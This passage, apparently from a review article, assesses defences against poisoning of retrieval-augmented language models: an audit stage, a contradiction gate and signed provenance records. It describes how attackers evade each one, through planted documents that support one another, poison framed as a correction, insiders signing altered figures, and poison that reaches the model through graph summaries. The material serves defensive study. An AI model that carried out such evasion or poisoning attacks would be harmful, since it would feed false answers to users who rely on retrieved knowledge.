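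The paper argues that the loss is acceptable because a refusal is never wrong, whereas the undefended system gives wrong answers without warning. That is a good reason in medicine or finance. But the paper's figure of 47% wrong answers for the undefended system includes partly correct ones. In the detailed results, 19% were simply wrong and 22% were partly correct.

An early version answered only 4% to 14% of clean questions. Three rounds of prompt changes raised the answer rate on SciFact from 14% to 74%. Nobody has tested other values for the 0.65 threshold. Each question needs three or four model calls, so the system takes 2.2 times as long as ordinary RAG and costs 2.8 times as much.

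### What happens without the audit

*Cordon-MAS* also removed the gate and the audit in turn. The table gives attack success averaged over two runs, next to the result for the undefended system from the main test.

| Dataset | No defence | Full design | Without the gate | Without the audit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SciFact | 62% | 3% | 31% | 51% |
| FiQA | 18% | 9% | 39% | 57% |
| HotpotQA | 29% | 7% | 35% | 43% |
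| MS-MARCO | 21% | 5% | 19% | 27% |
| NQ | 8% | 5% | 23% | 25% |
| Mean | 28% | 6% | 29% | 41% |

Without the audit, the attack succeeded more often than against the undefended system on every dataset except SciFact, even though the synthesiser still never saw a retrieved passage. The columns come from different runs, so small gaps may be noise, but the gaps on FiQA and NQ are large. One likely reason is that the synthesiser is instructed not to use its own knowledge, so it has to work with whatever claims it receives, whereas an undefended model can use its knowledge to reject false ones.

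Keeping the text away from the final model therefore gave no protection by itself. It meant that the final model had to accept the audit's verdict, which helps when the verdict is right but does harm otherwise.

### Planted documents that support one another

The audit assumes that a planted claim lacks support from other documents. An attacker can violate this assumption by planting several documents that agree. Suppose three passages name Fuji and three name Everest. Each Fuji claim now has the support of two of the five other claims, or 0.4. Leaving out one Fuji claim changes little, because two others remain, so its influence might be 0.1:

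risk = 0.1 × (1 − 0.4) = 0.06

The audit approves all three. Even with the highest possible influence of 1, the risk would be 0.6, which is too low for rejection.

*Cordon-MAS* tested three attacks designed against the audit. When planted documents supported one another, 70% of the planted claims passed the audit, and 63% of attacks got through the whole pipeline. Attacks that planted contradictory evidence to confuse the gate got through 33% of the time, and those that imitated the form of honest claims got through 17% of the time. The paper also gives attack success rates of 8% to 10% for the mutually supporting documents, but it calculated these by scaling the audit figures, not by judging answers.

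The main test drew its questions with one random seed, a number that fixes the random choices in an experiment. In a larger test with another seed and about 100 SciFact questions, the attack succeeded on 47%, compared with 2% in the main test. The audit had rejected every planted claim on SciFact in the main test, but it approved nearly all of them in the larger one. The paper attributes this to the second draw happening to include more questions whose planted passages agreed with one another. The gap is far outside the normal variation for samples of 50 and 100, so the headline figure of 2.1% reflects a favourable draw at least as much as the defence itself.

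To fix this weakness, the model in a revised audit also judges whether each claim is plausible given what it already knows, and implausible claims are treated as high risk however many documents agree. This cut the attack success rate in the larger SciFact test from 47% to 26.5%, compared with 65% with no defence. Poison framed as a correction, in the style of CorruptRAG, was about as hard to stop. With five such passages per question on SciFact, the attack succeeded 62% of the time without a defence, 60% with the original audit and 26% with the revised one. On NQ, the success rate fell from 10% without a defence to zero.

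The revision brings back the weakness of TrustRAG's second stage, since a model can't judge whether a company's travel limit is £60 or £80. Using several models wouldn't provide the missing independence either. Mohanty and colleagues gave a panel of three models the same passages, and the models agreed up to 96% of the time while the attack succeeded on nearly 99% of questions.

### The contradiction gate

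A much simpler design also takes the decision away from the answering model. Sadowski and Chudziak (2026), in *Solving Versus Verifying*, studied tax calculations, not retrieval. They made 108 faulty versions of 91 short descriptions of a taxpayer's situation by inserting a contradictory fact. In one, Alice and Bob file both jointly and separately in 2017. Each model could return an amount of tax or decline to answer.

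The four models that were most accurate on normal cases (GPT-5 mini, Qwen3.7-Plus, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Kimi K2.5) declined at most 15% of the contradictory cases. On 63% to 76% they returned the amount that was correct before the contradiction, with no warning. When asked in a separate call only to check the facts, the same models flagged 75% to 83% of the contradictions. GPT-5 mini, for example, calculated $6,621 for Alice, then identified the conflict when asked to check the same text.

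The contradiction gate connects the two calls. If the checking call reports a contradiction, software discards the amount and returns no answer. This raised the share of contradictory cases that went unanswered to between 70% and 83% across six models. On normal cases, accuracy fell by at most 5.1 points, because the checker wrongly reported a contradiction in 0% to 5.5% of them. Having a model solve each case three times and declining to answer when the results differed caught only 11% to 35% of the contradictions.

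The checker was reliable only for a narrow question. It caught 95% to 97% of conflicts over filing status but only 30% to 59% of conflicts over dependants, partly because tax law allows someone to have a child and claim no dependants. It also reported missing facts in 80% of the normal cases, so a gate that acted on that verdict would have blocked most of those cases.

Sadowski and Chudziak did not test poisoning, and an attacker would behave differently from a careless client. Planted passages that fill the top-k, or that present the target answer as a recent update, may leave no contradiction to find. An attacker who wants a refusal could get one by planting any passage that contradicts the rest. Unpoisoned collections also contain contradictions, such as an old policy beside its replacement, and the gate would decline to answer there too.

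The gate can only withhold an answer, so a mistake leaves the user without that answer. The audit also chooses which claims to pass on, so a mistake can remove the true claim and leave the false one.

### Signed records of a document's origin

Comparing passages can't settle which are true if the attacker may have written most of them. *Cordon-MAS* proposes, but does not test, using a signal from outside the passages, such as the authority of the source or a cryptographic signature. Suppose the document with the £80 travel limit carries the finance department's signature, and the £60 figure comes from an unsigned wiki page. The system could then prefer £80 without relying on a vote, the model's memory or search rank.

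To sign a set of documents, the publisher computes a hash for each one, a short fingerprint that changes if the file does. The publisher then lists the hashes in a manifest and signs it with a private key. Anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the private key signed the list and that no file has changed since. A custody record adds a signed entry for each later edit or transfer.

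Such records could also improve the audit's measure of support by letting it count publishers rather than documents. One attacker's five pages would then count as one source instead of five.

In *Trust Mechanisms for Offline Generative AI at the Edge*, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis (2026) tested signed collections on a Raspberry Pi 5, a cheap single-board computer. Checking the signature and hashes for 950 passages took about 4.4 milliseconds, while embedding the passages took 29 minutes. However, signatures and hashes alone stopped only three of nine attacks on the update process. The collections that passed these checks included an outdated one, an expired one and one signed with a key the publisher had revoked.

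A stricter check also required a version number higher than the installed collection's, an unexpired date, a valid key and a matching embedding model. It stopped all nine attacks and took almost no extra time. The first version of that check accepted a signature from any trusted key but checked revocation only for the key named in the manifest, so a manifest signed with a revoked key could pass if it named the current one.

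### What a valid record leaves open

In the last test, Feretzakis and Papaspyridis added 150 poisoned passages, five for each of 30 questions, and signed the new collection with the publisher's valid key. The collection passed every check. Qwen2.5 3B answered all 30 questions correctly before the update and none afterwards. It gave the target answer to 14 and declined to answer 15. Planted passages filled almost all of the three places in the prompt, so this was close to the worst case. Checking whether the passages supported the answer stopped only one of the 14 target answers, because the planted passages supported them.

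The same limit applies to photographs and video, where signed records are more common. C2PA (2025), the industry coalition behind the main standard, states that its records don't show whether the provenance data is "true", only whether it is well formed. *Verifying Provenance of Digital Media* (2026) adds that the standard allows some parts of a file to change without breaking the integrity check. A signed history can also be incomplete, because it can't reveal events that nobody recorded (*Trustworthy synthetic visual media*, 2026).

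A valid record shows whose key signed a file in a document collection and that the protected content hasn't changed. It doesn't show that the signer was honest or well informed, or that nobody stole the key. *RAGShield* (Patil, 2026) describes an employee with a valid key who changes a number and signs the result. Checking signatures alone doesn't catch this. Similarity filters miss it too, because a passage that gives a tax deduction as $65,000 has a similarity of 0.9998 to one that gives $15,000.

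Patil's alternative extracts the numbers and compares them across documents. It caught all 430 altered values in a test on five US tax publications. But the test altered only values that appeared in at least two passages, and only 86 of the 199 values in the collection did. The other 113 had no second source to compare against, so this method also depends on agreement between sources.

Signed records also exclude genuine documents that nobody has registered. *Poisoning Attacks and Collaborative Defense Framework for LightRAG-Based Construction Regulation Knowledge*, a November 2026 thesis, tested a filter that blocked every document missing from an approved list of hashes. The filter protected a system that answered questions about UK building rules, which the government updates by amendment. It didn't check a document's content, so it would block a genuine new amendment that nobody had registered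 as well as a forged one.

The thesis measured no loss of correct answers when the filter blocked a genuine amendment, though some loss would be expected. The system, LightRAG, also builds a graph of the things its documents mention, with written descriptions of each thing and of the links between them. The filter blocked the amendment's own passages, but the amendment's wording still reached the prompt through those descriptions in 14 of the 16 cases that could be checked. The descriptions don't record which document they came from, and poison reached the model by the same route. An operator who wants to keep a document away from the answering model therefore has to block the document and everything the system has derived from it, including summaries and graph entries.
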